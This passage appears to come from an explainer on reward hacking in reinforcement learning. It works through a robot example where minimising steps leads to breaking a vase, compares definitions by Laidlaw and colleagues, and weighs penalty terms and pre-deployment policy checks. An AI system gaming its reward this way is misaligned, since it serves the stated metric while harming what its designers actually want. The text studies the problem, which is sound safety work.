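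*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the best policy for the stated reward is hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as a person's usual behaviour. The two rewards must also be correlated on what the reference policy does. If the person always takes the long route, training on the step count is hacking when the vase is worth 10 steps, because the resulting policy scores −14 on the true reward and the person scores −8. When the vase is worth 2 steps, the policy scores −6, which is better than the person's score, so it isn't hacking. In both cases, the person never touches the vase, so the step count and the person's true reward agree at every step the person takes, and recordings of that person would not reveal the problem.

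One remedy is to penalise breaking the vase, as ChronoSRL penalises backward steps. The robot then takes the long route if the penalty is more than 4 steps. But someone has to think of the vase and choose a penalty, and Abel and colleagues quote earlier researchers on how hard it is to set one even for a scuffed wall. The re-rendering used for the drawers would not help, because it would show the vase intact in the images being scored. It removes any reward for disturbing other objects but adds no penalty for breaking them.

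Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then checking the policy itself before relying on it. For this robot, the check would work only if the test room had a vase on the short route.
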